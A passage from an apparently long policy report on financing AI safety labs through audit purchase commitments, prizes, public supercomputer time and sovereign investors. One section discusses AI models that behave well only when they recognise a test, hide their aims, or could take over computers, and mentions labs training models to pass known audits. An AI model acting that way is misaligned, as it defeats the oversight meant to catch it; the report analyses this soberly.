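Labs could game a fixed price by doing cheaper audits. A lab that cut its cost per audit from $1.2 million to $0.7 million by sending junior staff and reusing old tests would gain $10 million a year on 20 audits. It could also split one audit into three by treating small updates as new models. Developers would learn which tests to expect and train their models to pass them. Repeat audits would catch some of this, and the judge could assign auditors at random, as the regulator did in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

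As another safeguard for products that are far from ready, the vaccine economists would have the country pay a small part of the price, so that it can turn down a vaccine that meets the specification but is no use to its people. Charging an AI developer in the same way would be a mistake, because a developer may prefer an audit that finds nothing, whereas a country wants a vaccine that works. If anyone shares the cost of an audit, it should be someone who relies on the result, such as an insurer or an agency that plans to use the model.

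Developers can also stop the whole scheme by refusing access, because nobody can audit an unreleased model without its developer's help. A vaccine maker doesn't need a competitor's permission to sell a dose. The commitment would work much better alongside a law that requires audits.

### Could a lab borrow against the promise?

The lab needs $50 million, equal to two and a half years of Lab A's spending, before it completes its first audit. GSK and Pfizer could pay for their factories themselves, but a lab would have to borrow from a bank against the governments' promise.

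The table shows what the promise is worth to the lab at 10% interest, assuming each year's income arrives at the end of the year and every audit qualifies. In each case the lab eventually sells 100 audits.

| What happens | Surplus over running costs, $ million a year | Value today, $ million | Gain or loss after the $50 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 audits a year at $2 million | 16 | 61 | +11 |
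| The same, but two years late | 16 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 audits a year at $2 million | 6.4 | 45 | −5 |
| 20 audits a year, and the governments force the price down to $1.6 million | 8 | 30 | −20 |

The third row may be the most realistic. If ten developers each release four important models a year, there are 40 models to audit, or eight for each of the five labs. The fund would then last twelve and a half years, and a lab would lose money even though the governments paid the full price as promised. To prevent this, the governments would have to promise a minimum number of audits each year as well as a total, and perhaps order repeat audits of older models to reach that minimum.

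A bank would also worry that the lab's work might not qualify. If it gave the lab an even chance of qualifying, it would value the best case at about $30 million, and the lab would still have to find $20 million from donors willing to lose it. The vaccine scheme also needed push funding. Its third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, received substantial development support in addition to the promise of sales.

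Two terms would make the promise easier to borrow against. The first would reserve a share of the fund for each lab that commits to a set number of audits, because a lab competing with four others for the money can't tell a bank how much it will get. The second would let labs sue if donors move the money to another purpose. Kremer and colleagues show that if donors can quietly do this, the simple form of commitment gives a firm no incentive to invest, and that a legal right to challenge the move restores the incentive.

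A commitment that is well designed for the buyer will leave the supplier little to spend on anything else, so the audits would provide only a little money for the lab's own research. In the best case, the lab earns a surplus of $80 million over five years and uses $50 million of it to recover its starting costs. The remaining $30 million, less interest, would run Lab A for up to 18 months. After the five years, the low price applies. If the lab had agreed to $1.3 million per audit, 20 audits a year would bring in only $2 million a year more than they cost.

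On the other hand, the governments would have no say in the lab's other work, and they couldn't cancel the contract because they disliked a finding. Few other kinds of government money come with so little interference. The main threat to the lab's mission would be its timetable, since a group that has to finish an audit every two and a half weeks may stop having new ideas about what to test.

### Why nobody can order an aligned model

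Vaccine trials can measure whether fewer vaccinated children fall ill, which is very close to what donors want. If the donors ignored audits and offered the $1 billion for an aligned frontier model, one that reliably does what people intend, the judge would have to rely mainly on the model's behaviour in tests. A model that shares its developers' aims could produce the same results as one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers are trying to tell the two apart by studying what happens inside the model, but no method is reliable enough to decide whether to pay out $1 billion.

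The worst failures may also be too rare to measure. If a model gets through 3 million tests without a failure, the judge can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a million requests. At a billion requests a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but nobody can safely test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over its developer's computers.

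A large reward would make the measurements less trustworthy, because every competitor would train its model on anything that resembled the published tests. The donors could keep the tests secret, but then a lab would have to invest without knowing what standard it had to meet, and no bank would lend to the lab.

The donors could also reserve the right to reject a model that passed the tests but seemed unsafe. That would bring back the hold-up problem, since a lab that had already spent its money would again depend on the donors' goodwill. It would also fail against a model that hid its aims well, which is the most important case, because the donors would see no reason to reject it. They would pay $1 billion and in effect certify the model as safe, leading other people to trust it with more than they should.

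## Prizes and why they cannot pay for large training runs

An inducement prize usually pays only the first or best entrant, while an advance market commitment can pay several suppliers. A lab that competes for a prize may get nothing, either because it fails or because someone else succeeds a month earlier. Prizes of a few million dollars have drawn good AI work from small teams, but most of it was built on models that other companies had already trained. To make up for the risk of losing, a prize meant to fund training would have to be several times the training cost, and the lab would still have to raise the money first.

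### How large the purse has to be

Suppose a lab spends *C* now for a probability *p* of winning a prize *V* after *T* years. If its backers could earn a return *r* a year elsewhere, their money would otherwise grow to *C*(1 + *r*)^*T* by the time the prize is due. The contest pays them *pV* on average, so they lose by entering unless

*pV*/(1 + *r*)^*T* ≥ *C*.

If a lab spends $1 billion on a training run, has a one-in-four chance of winning, waits three years for the prize and needs a 15% annual return, the purse has to be about $6.1 billion. At that return, $1 billion grows to $1.52 billion in three years, and the purse has to be four times that to make up for the odds. The table shows the required purse when one assumption changes at a time.

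| Assumption changed | Purse needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | $6.1 billion |
| Backers want 30% a year | $8.8 billion |
| The chance of winning is one in ten | $15.2 billion |
| The prize takes ten years to win | $16.2 billion |
| The lab spends $20 billion, Lab C's budget for a year | $122 billion |

A prize can take ten years to pay out. Britain's modern Longitude Prize, for a quick test that helps doctors choose an antibiotic, opened in 2014 and paid its winner £8 million in 2024.

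These purses are also calculated as if backers cared only about the average result. In the first example, backers would lose the whole billion three times in four, and no bank would lend on those terms.

### What the losers spend

A lab's chance of winning falls as more labs enter. Suppose four labs each spend $1 billion, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of solving the problem. If several succeed, each is equally likely to be first. There is a 68% chance that at least one lab succeeds, but each lab has only a 17% chance of winning, so the purse has to rise to $8.9 billion. With ten labs, it would have to be $16.1 billion.

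The four labs spend $4 billion between them. A government that paid for one attempt at a time and stopped at the first success would spend $2.7 billion on average for the same 68% chance, although it might wait twelve years instead of three. The extra spending buys speed, which could be worth having. But if all four labs try much the same method, their chances are not independent, and the extra attempts add little to the chance of success.

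### Contests in which entrants outspent the purse

Entrants in famous contests have often spent far more than they could win. About two dozen teams competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE spent roughly $100 million in total. The winning team spent about $25 million, which came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen.

The entry condition leaves out whatever the entrant gains apart from the prize. If *B* is the present value of the publicity, later sales and knowledge it expects, it enters when

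*pV*/(1 + *r*)^*T* + *B* ≥ *C*.

Even if Allen had been certain of winning immediately, *B* would have had to be at least $15 million. It probably was, since he licensed the design to Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic, which wanted to sell tourist flights, and he also had the distinction of having paid for the first private crewed spacecraft.

The Google Lunar XPRIZE, launched in 2007, offered $30 million, most of it for the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back pictures. The organisers extended the deadline several times, and the contest ended in 2018 with the $20 million grand prize unclaimed. One entrant, SpaceIL, had raised most of its roughly $100 million budget from donors who wanted an Israeli spacecraft on the Moon. It continued without the prize, and its lander crashed on the Moon in 2019. Japan's ispace, which managed another team, raised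 about $90 million from investors who hoped it would sell deliveries to the Moon.

Netflix offered $1 million for software that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% better than its own system. Entrants mostly spent time, and in return they got 100 million real ratings to study. In 2009 two teams finished with the same score, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier took the whole prize. Netflix never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

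AI companies now pursue even smaller prizes for the prestige. According to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*, OpenAI claims to have solved one of seven famous mathematics problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. In mid-2025, OpenAI's revenue was more than $1 million an hour.

A safety lab without products has a much smaller *B*. A win might bring it donors and recruits, but it has no product to sell afterwards. If it promises its backers future sales to cover the gap between the prize and the cost of the training run, it takes on the commercial pressure it was trying to avoid.

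### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA handled the cash problem better than most prize sponsors. In its AI Cyber Challenge, announced in 2023, DARPA asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and it paid them in three stages.

| Stage | Payment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | $1 million in advance to each of seven small businesses | $7 million |
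| Semifinal, August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven finalists | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

These payments add up to the $29.5 million that DARPA (2024) gave as the contest's total. Trail of Bits (2025), a small New York security company, received one of the $1 million advances and came second in the final. It received $6 million in all, half of it before the final. A team could therefore hire people with DARPA's money before the contest ended, which a normal prize doesn't allow.

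Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each gave every team $50,000 of model credits for the final, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier). They repaired 43 of these, and also found 18 real flaws already in the code.

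Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to accept their prizes. DARPA and its partner agency for health research then added $1.4 million for teams that helped install the technology in software used by critical infrastructure. This was sensible, because a contest that ends once the prizes are awarded may produce something nobody uses, as Netflix found.

The contest was cheap partly because nobody had to train a frontier model for it. The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models in the final round, only $82,000 of it on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That total excludes two years of salaries, but it is still tiny compared with the billions the model developers had spent. The whole $29.5 million would fund Lab B for three weeks or Lab C for 13 hours.

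### Prizes on top of somebody else's model

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Half of the money is for the first AI model to enter an approved competition and perform at the level of a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The aim is a publicly shared model, and smaller progress prizes reward steps towards it.

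Team Numina won $131,072 in the first progress contest, which drew 1,161 teams (AIMO Prize, *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*). Numina solved 29 of the 50 problems. The chipmaker NVIDIA won the second contest in 2025 by solving 34 (NVIDIA, *Math Test?*). It gave its $262,144 to charity and reused the work in its own models, so the prize money clearly wasn't its reason for entering. In 2026 the prize attracted over 4,000 teams and awarded more than $2.5 million (Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers*, 2026).

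In the third contest, the highest leaderboard score was 46. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry that scored 42 using an off-the-shelf model with no further training. Its results suggest that entrants gain more from a better starting model than from clever ways of combining answers. The prize does not repay the developer of that starting model for the large cost of training it.

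NVIDIA's later work shows the same division of costs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one above the gold threshold. Its run during the competition took about 4,800 chip-hours, or roughly $14,000 at $3 per chip-hour. That excludes two earlier rounds of extra training, which used 512 and 1,088 chips at once, and the training of the underlying model, which NVIDIA had also paid for. Google and OpenAI had reached gold a year earlier, but the $5 million prize did not persuade either company to share its model.

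ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI, also requires winners to publish their code. Its 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, and the best of them scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nobody won the grand prize. ARC Prize paid $50,000 for the best paper. The five prizes for high scores totaled another $50,000, including $25,000 for the top score, which is an average of about $34 per team entered.

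ARC Prize offered $2 million in prizes for 2026, including $850,000 for agents that learn to play unfamiliar games (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*). An agent that scores 100% wins $700,000, which carries over to the next year if nobody claims it. Another $75,000 goes to the top scores, whatever they are, and $75,000 goes to the best published entries at two earlier milestone deadlines. The three teams that shared the first $37,500 in milestone prizes in June all used small open models from bigger companies (ARC Prize, 2026).

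In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Each test cost less than $30,000 to run. Astra could not compete for the prize, because ARC Prize bars systems that need an internet connection and OpenAI does not publish the model. To compete, OpenAI would have had to publish a model worth far more than the $700,000 prize. Contests that require openness suit a nonprofit safety lab better, since it may intend to publish anyway.

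### What alignment prizes have produced

Safety prizes have mostly paid for ideas and tests. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which is unrelated to ARC Prize, asked for ways to make a model's answers reflect the information it has, even when a false answer would look better to its trainers. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, which would fund Lab A for five days. The judges tried to think of a case in which each proposal would fail, and no proposal solved the whole problem, but the contest gave the centre a large set of partial ideas and objections to them.

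The Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, but the judges awarded no first or second prizes. Researchers at Google then tried a bigger model and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks. SafeBench, another $250,000 competition, awarded prizes to eight new safety tests in 2025.

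These contests relied on expert judges. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that a computer can score. Entrants receive a maths problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem changed slightly, for example if a triangle had different side lengths. The organisers know the answer from running the model on the altered problems, but entrants are meant to find it by examining the model's internal workings. In early trials on one small model, two simple methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

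The organisers will run each entry on their own machines against 30 unpublished problems, and entrants can apply for free computing while they develop their methods. The organisers expect 20 to 40 good entries, about a hundredth of the number of teams in the main AIMO contest. The task is relevant to safety because a model that works only on familiar problems may fail once people rely on it. But a good score wouldn't show that a method can detect a model hiding its aims, and nobody has an answer key for testing that.

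### Do prizes cause innovation?

The best long-run evidence comes from farm machinery. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered between 1839 and 1939. The prizes greatly increased competition and improved the quality of patents at the time. The effects were especially clear when the society rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, which makes it less likely that they arose because the society picked fields in which inventors were already making rapid progress. Inventors who switched from other projects explain only part of the increase.

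Medals worked particularly well. An earlier working paper by Brunt and colleagues went further, concluding that medals mattered more than money. Medals presumably helped manufacturers sell machines, which fits the idea that much of a prize's incentive comes from publicity and later sales. This is encouraging for a sponsor who wants researchers to try inexpensive ideas, but a lab that won a medal would still need money for a computing cluster.

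### Could a better design pay for a training run?

The strongest argument for large prizes is that a funder can award them in stages. The $1 billion project could have three one-year stages, each costing $333 million with a 63% chance of success, which keeps the overall chance at one in four. A prize of $608 million per stage would then satisfy the entry condition, and the funder would pay at most $1.8 billion instead of $6.1 billion. The saving is large because the lab stops spending if it fails early and waits only a year for each prize. The first prize would also more than cover the cost of the second stage, so the lab would need $333 million of outside money instead of $1 billion.

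This calculation assumes one entrant. With several, the funder must either pay every lab that passes a stage or accept that each lab has a lower chance of winning. The funder also needs a meaningful test of safety after a third of the work, which is as hard to write as the test in Lab B's milestone contract. If only one lab can afford to enter, staged prizes are effectively the same as NASA's milestone payments.

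A government could also offer a larger prize. A $6.1 billion prize would be about 4% of what the US federal government spends on research and development in a year. But frontier companies would probably win it for work they were already doing. Anthropic spends about that much every six months on computing that serves no customers. Paying the first lab to reach a target also encourages labs to rush when they need time to test carefully. And a legislature would have to keep its promise for years, which prize funders don't always manage. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, announced essay prizes on AI of up to $1.5 million. Both the exchange and the fund collapsed two months later.

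Under retroactive funding, a funder promises to reward work that later turns out to have been valuable, rather than naming a target in advance. Investors pay a lab now in return for a share of the reward. Optimism, a blockchain project, has paid large retroactive awards, including tokens worth about $100 million to 501 projects in one round in early 2024. Those projects mostly served its own users, so Optimism could see which ones people relied on.

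A lab can solve the timing problem by selling the reward to investors, who provide cash before the work begins. The entry condition still has to be met, now by the investors. If they spread their money over many projects and accept a return of 8% a year instead of 15%, the prize required in the example falls from $6.1 billion to $5 billion. If they also think there's only an even chance that the funder will pay, the required prize doubles to $10 billion.

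Judges can also disagree about the value of research after its effects are known. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as safety research. The method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. One judge would give it the largest award available, while another would say it sped up the race to build more dangerous systems. An investor who can't predict which judge will decide won't pay much for a share.

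### Safety problems that suit a prize

A prize works well when many people can afford to try, the sponsor can check the result cheaply, and entrants cannot see the test in advance. Finding ways past a model's safeguards meets all three conditions. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard on Claude and paid $55,000 in total to the people who succeeded. Finding planted flaws in models or software also meets the conditions, as does predicting when a model will fail, if the organisers can run the model to check the predictions.

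Prize money for research on possible hidden aims in a model is better spent on many small awards for ideas, judged by experts who expect most of the ideas to fail. Even then, the sponsor should be ready to give no first prize.

Prizes leave a lab as free as an advance market commitment does, but they are a poor source of income even for Lab A. Three of its staff cost about $430,000 over six months. With a one-in-ten chance of winning, the lab would need a prize of $4.6 million to justify that spending, which is more than DARPA paid the overall winner of its final. Lab A should enter when it wants to build the tool anyway, and should not include prize money in its expected income.

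## Public computing time in place of cash

A lab has to pay for computing long before it can win a prize, and free computing time (in-kind compute) removes that expense from the start. Computing takes about 60% of Lab B's and Lab C's budgets, so free time on large enough machines could replace most of the revenue they need. The public schemes of late 2026 are far too small for that. They could supply most of the computing Lab A needs, but computing is only about a quarter of Lab A's budget.

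### What the schemes offer

The US National Science Foundation is turning the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that began in January 2024, into a permanent programme. NAIRR pools time on machines that universities, federal agencies and companies already run. Its partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). The hardware depends on the provider, so NAIRR has no fixed number of chips. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) recommends NAIRR for training jobs that need hundreds of NVIDIA's H100 or A100 chips, and for credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

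Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that the NAIRR pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The National Science Foundation has now awarded $35 million over five years for a centre whose listed tasks include coordinating the providers, running a shared website and training users, but not buying chips.

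The UK's AI Research Resource has its own machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UKRI, the national research funder. UKRI also offers time on Zenith, a new Cambridge machine with AMD chips. UKRI's largest awards came through the *AI open access call* (2026), which offered up to 1.4 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) per project. The call had 8 million chip-hours in total, enough for five awards of the maximum size. It closed in July, so a lab that needs machines in December has to use a route with smaller awards or wait for another call.

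The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with the EU and member states and shares out time on them. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 AI chips as of January, with 27,104 more on the way. EuroHPC JU has also chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with data, training and technical help.

| Scheme | Chips | Largest award | Who can apply | Wait |
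| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR (US) | A changing pool that includes H100s and A100s | Depends on the machine | US researchers and educators | 6 to 11 weeks; 2 weeks for small awards |
| AI Research Resource, open call (UK) | 5,448 GH200s | 1.4 million chip-hours | UK researchers and developers, for AI in science | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |
| AI Research Resource, Gateway route (UK) | The same, or Zenith's MI355Xs | 10,000 chip-hours | UK researchers in universities, companies and other bodies | About a month |
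| EuroHPC, Large Scale access | A100s, H100s, H200s, GH200s and AMD's MI250Xs across all machines | About 4.1 million chip-hours | Firms in the EU and associated countries; free for small ones | 2 to 4 weeks |
| EuroHPC, Extreme Scale access | The same | Depends on the machine | Any field of science, industry or the public sector | 6 months |

The NAIRR waiting times come from Granted, a grants database, and are for the pilot. Granted also lists a limit of 4.64 million chip-hours for one project on MareNostrum 5, a Spanish supercomputer, but a monthly cap of 339,000 limits a one-year project to about 4.1 million. A new project may not get even that much, because MareNostrum 5 and part of LUMI, in Finland, had stopped taking new projects due to high demand, according to the same listing.

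A nonprofit may get much less computing time than a start-up. According to LUMI, start-ups and small firms use EuroHPC's industrial routes for free, while other companies pay for what they use. Research institutes normally apply through a separate science route, where awards in late 2025 ran from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A node is a server, typically with four chips, so the most an institute could get was about 360,000 chip-hours, less than a tenth of the start-up's limit. Lab B would be badly placed either way. With 300 staff, it is too big to count as a small or medium-sized firm under EU rules.

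### What the time is worth

Granted values 50,000 chip-hours at about $150,000, or $3 each, which matches the price assumed for the three labs. A thousand chips running for a year use 8.76 million chip-hours, worth $26.3 million at $3 each or $17.5 million at $2. The table values each award at $3 per chip-hour and shows how long it would cover Lab B's and Lab C's computing. A different price would change the dollar values but not the times, because the labs' computing bills would change in the same proportion.

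| Award | Chip-hours | Value | Lab B's computing | Lab C's computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Gateway route | 10,000 | $30,000 | 51 minutes | 1 minute |
| UK start-up award, at most | 1 million | $3 million | 3.5 days | 2 hours |
| UK open call, at most | 1.4 million | $4.2 million | 5 days | 3 hours |
| MareNostrum 5 for a year, at most | 4.1 million | $12 million | 2 weeks | 9 hours |
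| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge, at most | 12.6 million | $38 million | 6 weeks | 28 hours |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | $143 million | 5.5 months | 4 days |

The largest award in the UK open call would cover nine months of Lab A's computing. Lab B would need about 74 awards of that size a year, and Lab C nearly 3,000. Even the whole of Isambard-AI would supply less than half of the computing Lab B needs, and if the government gave Lab B the whole machine, every other British research team would lose access to it.

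Published training runs also suggest that a public machine can train a capable model but may be too small for a frontier one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, so a year on MareNostrum 5 might be enough for an equally efficient lab. Swiss universities have trained a respectable open model, Apertus, on a public machine. But Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which is two thirds of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 250 million hours in 2025. Training Grok 4, which was no longer at the frontier by late 2026, would occupy Isambard-AI for about five years.

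The EU has tried concentrating public computing time on one project. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge up to 2.5% of its total capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. If the 2.5% applies to all of EuroHPC's chips, including those that had not yet arrived in January, EUROPA would get up to about 1,400 chips.

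EUROPA looks unlikely to show that Europe "can match the best", although the European Commission quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying it would. EUROPA would have about a twentieth of the chip-hours estimated for Grok 4, and some of its chips may be much older. A model with 400 billion parameters can still be weak if its developers lack the computing time to train it for long.

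Larger public machines may come from EuroHPC JU, which plans "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each (EuroHPC JU, 2026, slides). It opened the call for them on 30 July (EuroHPC JU, 2026, call). A gigafactory of 100,000 chips could do about a fifth of Lab C's computing if no one else used it.

### What the lab still has to pay for

If public machines covered all their computing, Lab A would still need $14.5 million a year for staff and security, Lab B $190 million and Lab C $8 billion. A lab can't pay salaries with chip-hours or borrow against them, and unused chip-hours expire when the project ends.

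In 2024, four start-ups in an earlier EU competition shared 8 million computing hours but only €1 million in cash, LUMI reported. An equal split would have given each 2 million hours and €250,000, enough to employ one person at Lab A for a year.

British rules can require a lab to contribute its own money. Companies and other non-academic bodies doing applied research must show that the free computing is no more than a set share of the project's costs. The limit is 70% for a small organisation's industrial research and 45% for its experimental development, which is closer to making a product. Suppose Lab A counts as small and wins the maximum 1.4 million chip-hours, worth $4.2 million at the assumed price of $3 each. To accept the award, it would have to spend at least $1.8 million of its own on an industrial research project, or $5.1 million on experimental development. Universities are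 exempt, so a safety lab might do better to join a university's application than to submit its own.

Data can also be expensive, especially if a lab pays experts to write or check it. Security is harder, because the lab doesn't control the building, the operator's staff or the list of other users. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* requires a second login code as well as a password. That is sensible for academic work, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence agency that wanted a frontier model's weights. Lab B could probably accept the risk for a model similar to ones already published, but Lab C could not.

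A lab also needs somewhere to run the model after training it. Public allocations last a year at most, and most of these machines run jobs from a queue instead of serving users at any hour. If Lab B wants outside researchers to test its model for three years, it has to publish the weights or rent machines for them.

### Queues, quotas and old chips

Training works best on many chips at once, but public machines ration them. MareNostrum 5's monthly cap equals about 460 chips running continuously. At that rate, a lab would need more than seven years to match Meta's 31 million chip-hours. UKRI's open call also sets quotas over the life of each project, so a lab can't save up its hours for one big run at the end.

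The awards suit a team that already has its staff and code. Gateway users must use their hours within three months and can't postpone the start date once UKRI has made the award, so a lab that applies before hiring may lose much of that time while new employees learn the system. A lab can use one of EuroHPC's small "Fast Lane" awards to check that its code runs before asking for more. EuroHPC JU promises a decision on these in four working days (*Fast Lane Access to AI factories*).

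The value of a chip-hour depends on the chip. The A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, does about a third as many calculations an hour as an H100 in typical training, so an award of a million A100 hours is worth nearer $1 million than $3 million. New machines can require extra engineering work. On Zenith, a common tool for spreading a training job over many servers works only within a single server of eight chips, so a lab would need to adapt its code to other tools. If this took two engineers a month, it would cost Lab A almost $50,000, more than a Gateway award is worth.

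Some awards come with publication rules. EuroHPC users must acknowledge the machine in their papers, take part in events and submit a report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. CSC, which runs LUMI, has a stricter rule for its largest Finnish awards and expects the results and intellectual property to be open. Openness usually suits a safety lab, but it becomes a problem if the lab discovers a cheap way to remove other models' safeguards or that its own model could help someone make a weapon. EUROPA must release its model openly, so its developers need an agreement with the Commission about what happens if the model does badly in safety tests.

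### Who chooses the work and who can stop it

Allocation panels can cause mission drift even though they award computing time rather than money. The UK open call favoured six areas: AI for scientific discovery, medicine, materials, fusion, quantum technology and engineering biology. AI safety was not one of them. A safety team could apply under "novel algorithms", but it would compete with fusion researchers for time on a machine meant to help them. The Gateway route explicitly welcomes work on AI that resists attacks and explains its decisions, but it offers less than 1% as much computing time.

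NAIRR's stated goals suit safety research better, since they include interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), security and trust. But its operations centre is also aligned with the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI. If demand for computing time exceeds supply, safety researchers could again have to describe their work as a contribution to some other goal.

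A separate body, the UK government fund Sovereign AI, judges applications from start-ups. It gives a few "strategically significant" companies up to a million chip-hours each. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could not supply that much in a year even with no other users. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' share. A nonprofit that tells companies their models are unsafe may struggle to seem strategically significant compared with a company that promises growth.

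The UK's selection method limits the panel's influence. Applicants to the open call reviewed one another's proposals, and UKRI could then use a lottery among those that scored well. A lab has less reason to change its research to please a panel when chance partly decides which good proposals win, but it also can't count on winning again the next year.

The operator of a shared machine can usually see who is running jobs and how large those jobs are, and its administrators may be able to read files too. The government can also interrupt the work. UKRI and the UK's business and science department reserve the right to pause access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", although they promise to reschedule the lost time. If Lab B got all its computing from the state and lost access for a month, it would still have to pay $12.5 million in staff costs, which rescheduling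 would not cover.

### Freer than money from customers

Despite these limits, free computing time leaves a lab with more independence than most sales would. The lab doesn't have to run a service or retain customers. Once it has the award, it can keep its computing time even if the approved project produces an unwelcome result. It also keeps its shares, as Sovereign AI describes computing time as government help that takes no equity.

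The largest UK award of computing time would save a lab $4.2 million. At the 7% fee of the contract research firm described earlier, the lab would need $60 million of contract work to earn that much, which is more than the whole published market for outside safety research. However, the lab could spend the fee on anything, while it has to use the computing time for the project it proposed.

A safety lab should take more care with free credits from companies, because NAIRR's partners include developers whose models it may want to test. An evaluator that uses OpenAI's credits to study OpenAI's model should make sure it can afford to finish the study if OpenAI withdraws them.

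Public computers have already supported safety research, mostly research that uses large models without training them. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation put $9 million into the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that runs large open models on a public supercomputer in Illinois. Researchers elsewhere can send in experiments that read or change what happens inside a model, even if the model is too big for their own university's machines. This is useful for interpretability, and it spares hundreds of teams from renting their own chips.

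The UK AI Security Institute says it has priority access to the country's AI Research Resource, which gives its own safety research priority over outside labs for computing time. An evaluation group working with the institute might therefore do better to request computing time as part of that work than to compete with fusion researchers in an open call.

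## Foreign governments and sovereign funds as customers and investors

Research contracts, prizes and public supercomputers can't pay for Lab C, but a few foreign governments could. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, plans to spend about $10 billion a year on AI, according to Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026). All of that money would cover half of Lab C's budget, but MGX spreads its investments over many companies and expects to make a profit.

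### Services, shares and data centres

Journalists use "sovereign deal" for three transactions. A state can buy AI services, a state fund can buy shares in a lab, or a state can supply money, land and electricity for a data centre. Only the sale of services is revenue. Selling shares raises cash that the lab has to justify with later sales, and a data centre is usually an expense because the lab rents the machines. RTÉ reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was helping to build data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and would be their first customer.

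Abu Dhabi has made all three kinds of deal with OpenAI. MGX owns shares in the company. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm that helped found MGX, is building the data centre, called Stargate UAE. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi also signed four agreements for OpenAI's services. One project turns regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that only one pilot exists, for food imports.

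Under another agreement, Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund that co-founded MGX, will use OpenAI's technology to analyse investments. A third, five-year agreement should bring OpenAI's business platform to the UAE's government, companies and schools, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Neither side seems to have announced a price.

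OpenAI reaches smaller states through a programme called OpenAI for Countries. The original offer included local data centres and a customised ChatGPT for citizens. In return, OpenAI expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its network of giant data centres, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*. Eleven countries had joined by January 2026, on very different terms. According to OpenAI, Estonia is putting ChatGPT into secondary schools, and Malta's programme combines an AI course with access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Chile's memorandum of November 2026 "sets no investment or purchasing commitment", according to OpenAI's announcement, so a lab should not count a similar document as income.

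### Announced totals and money paid

The table lists the main deals up to early December 2026. The third column gives the announced size of the whole deal, and the fourth gives what the state or its fund is known to have paid.

| Deal | Type | Announced | State's own money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX and Anthropic | Shares | Rounds of $30 billion and $65 billion in 2026, then the flotation | Not public | Holds shares |
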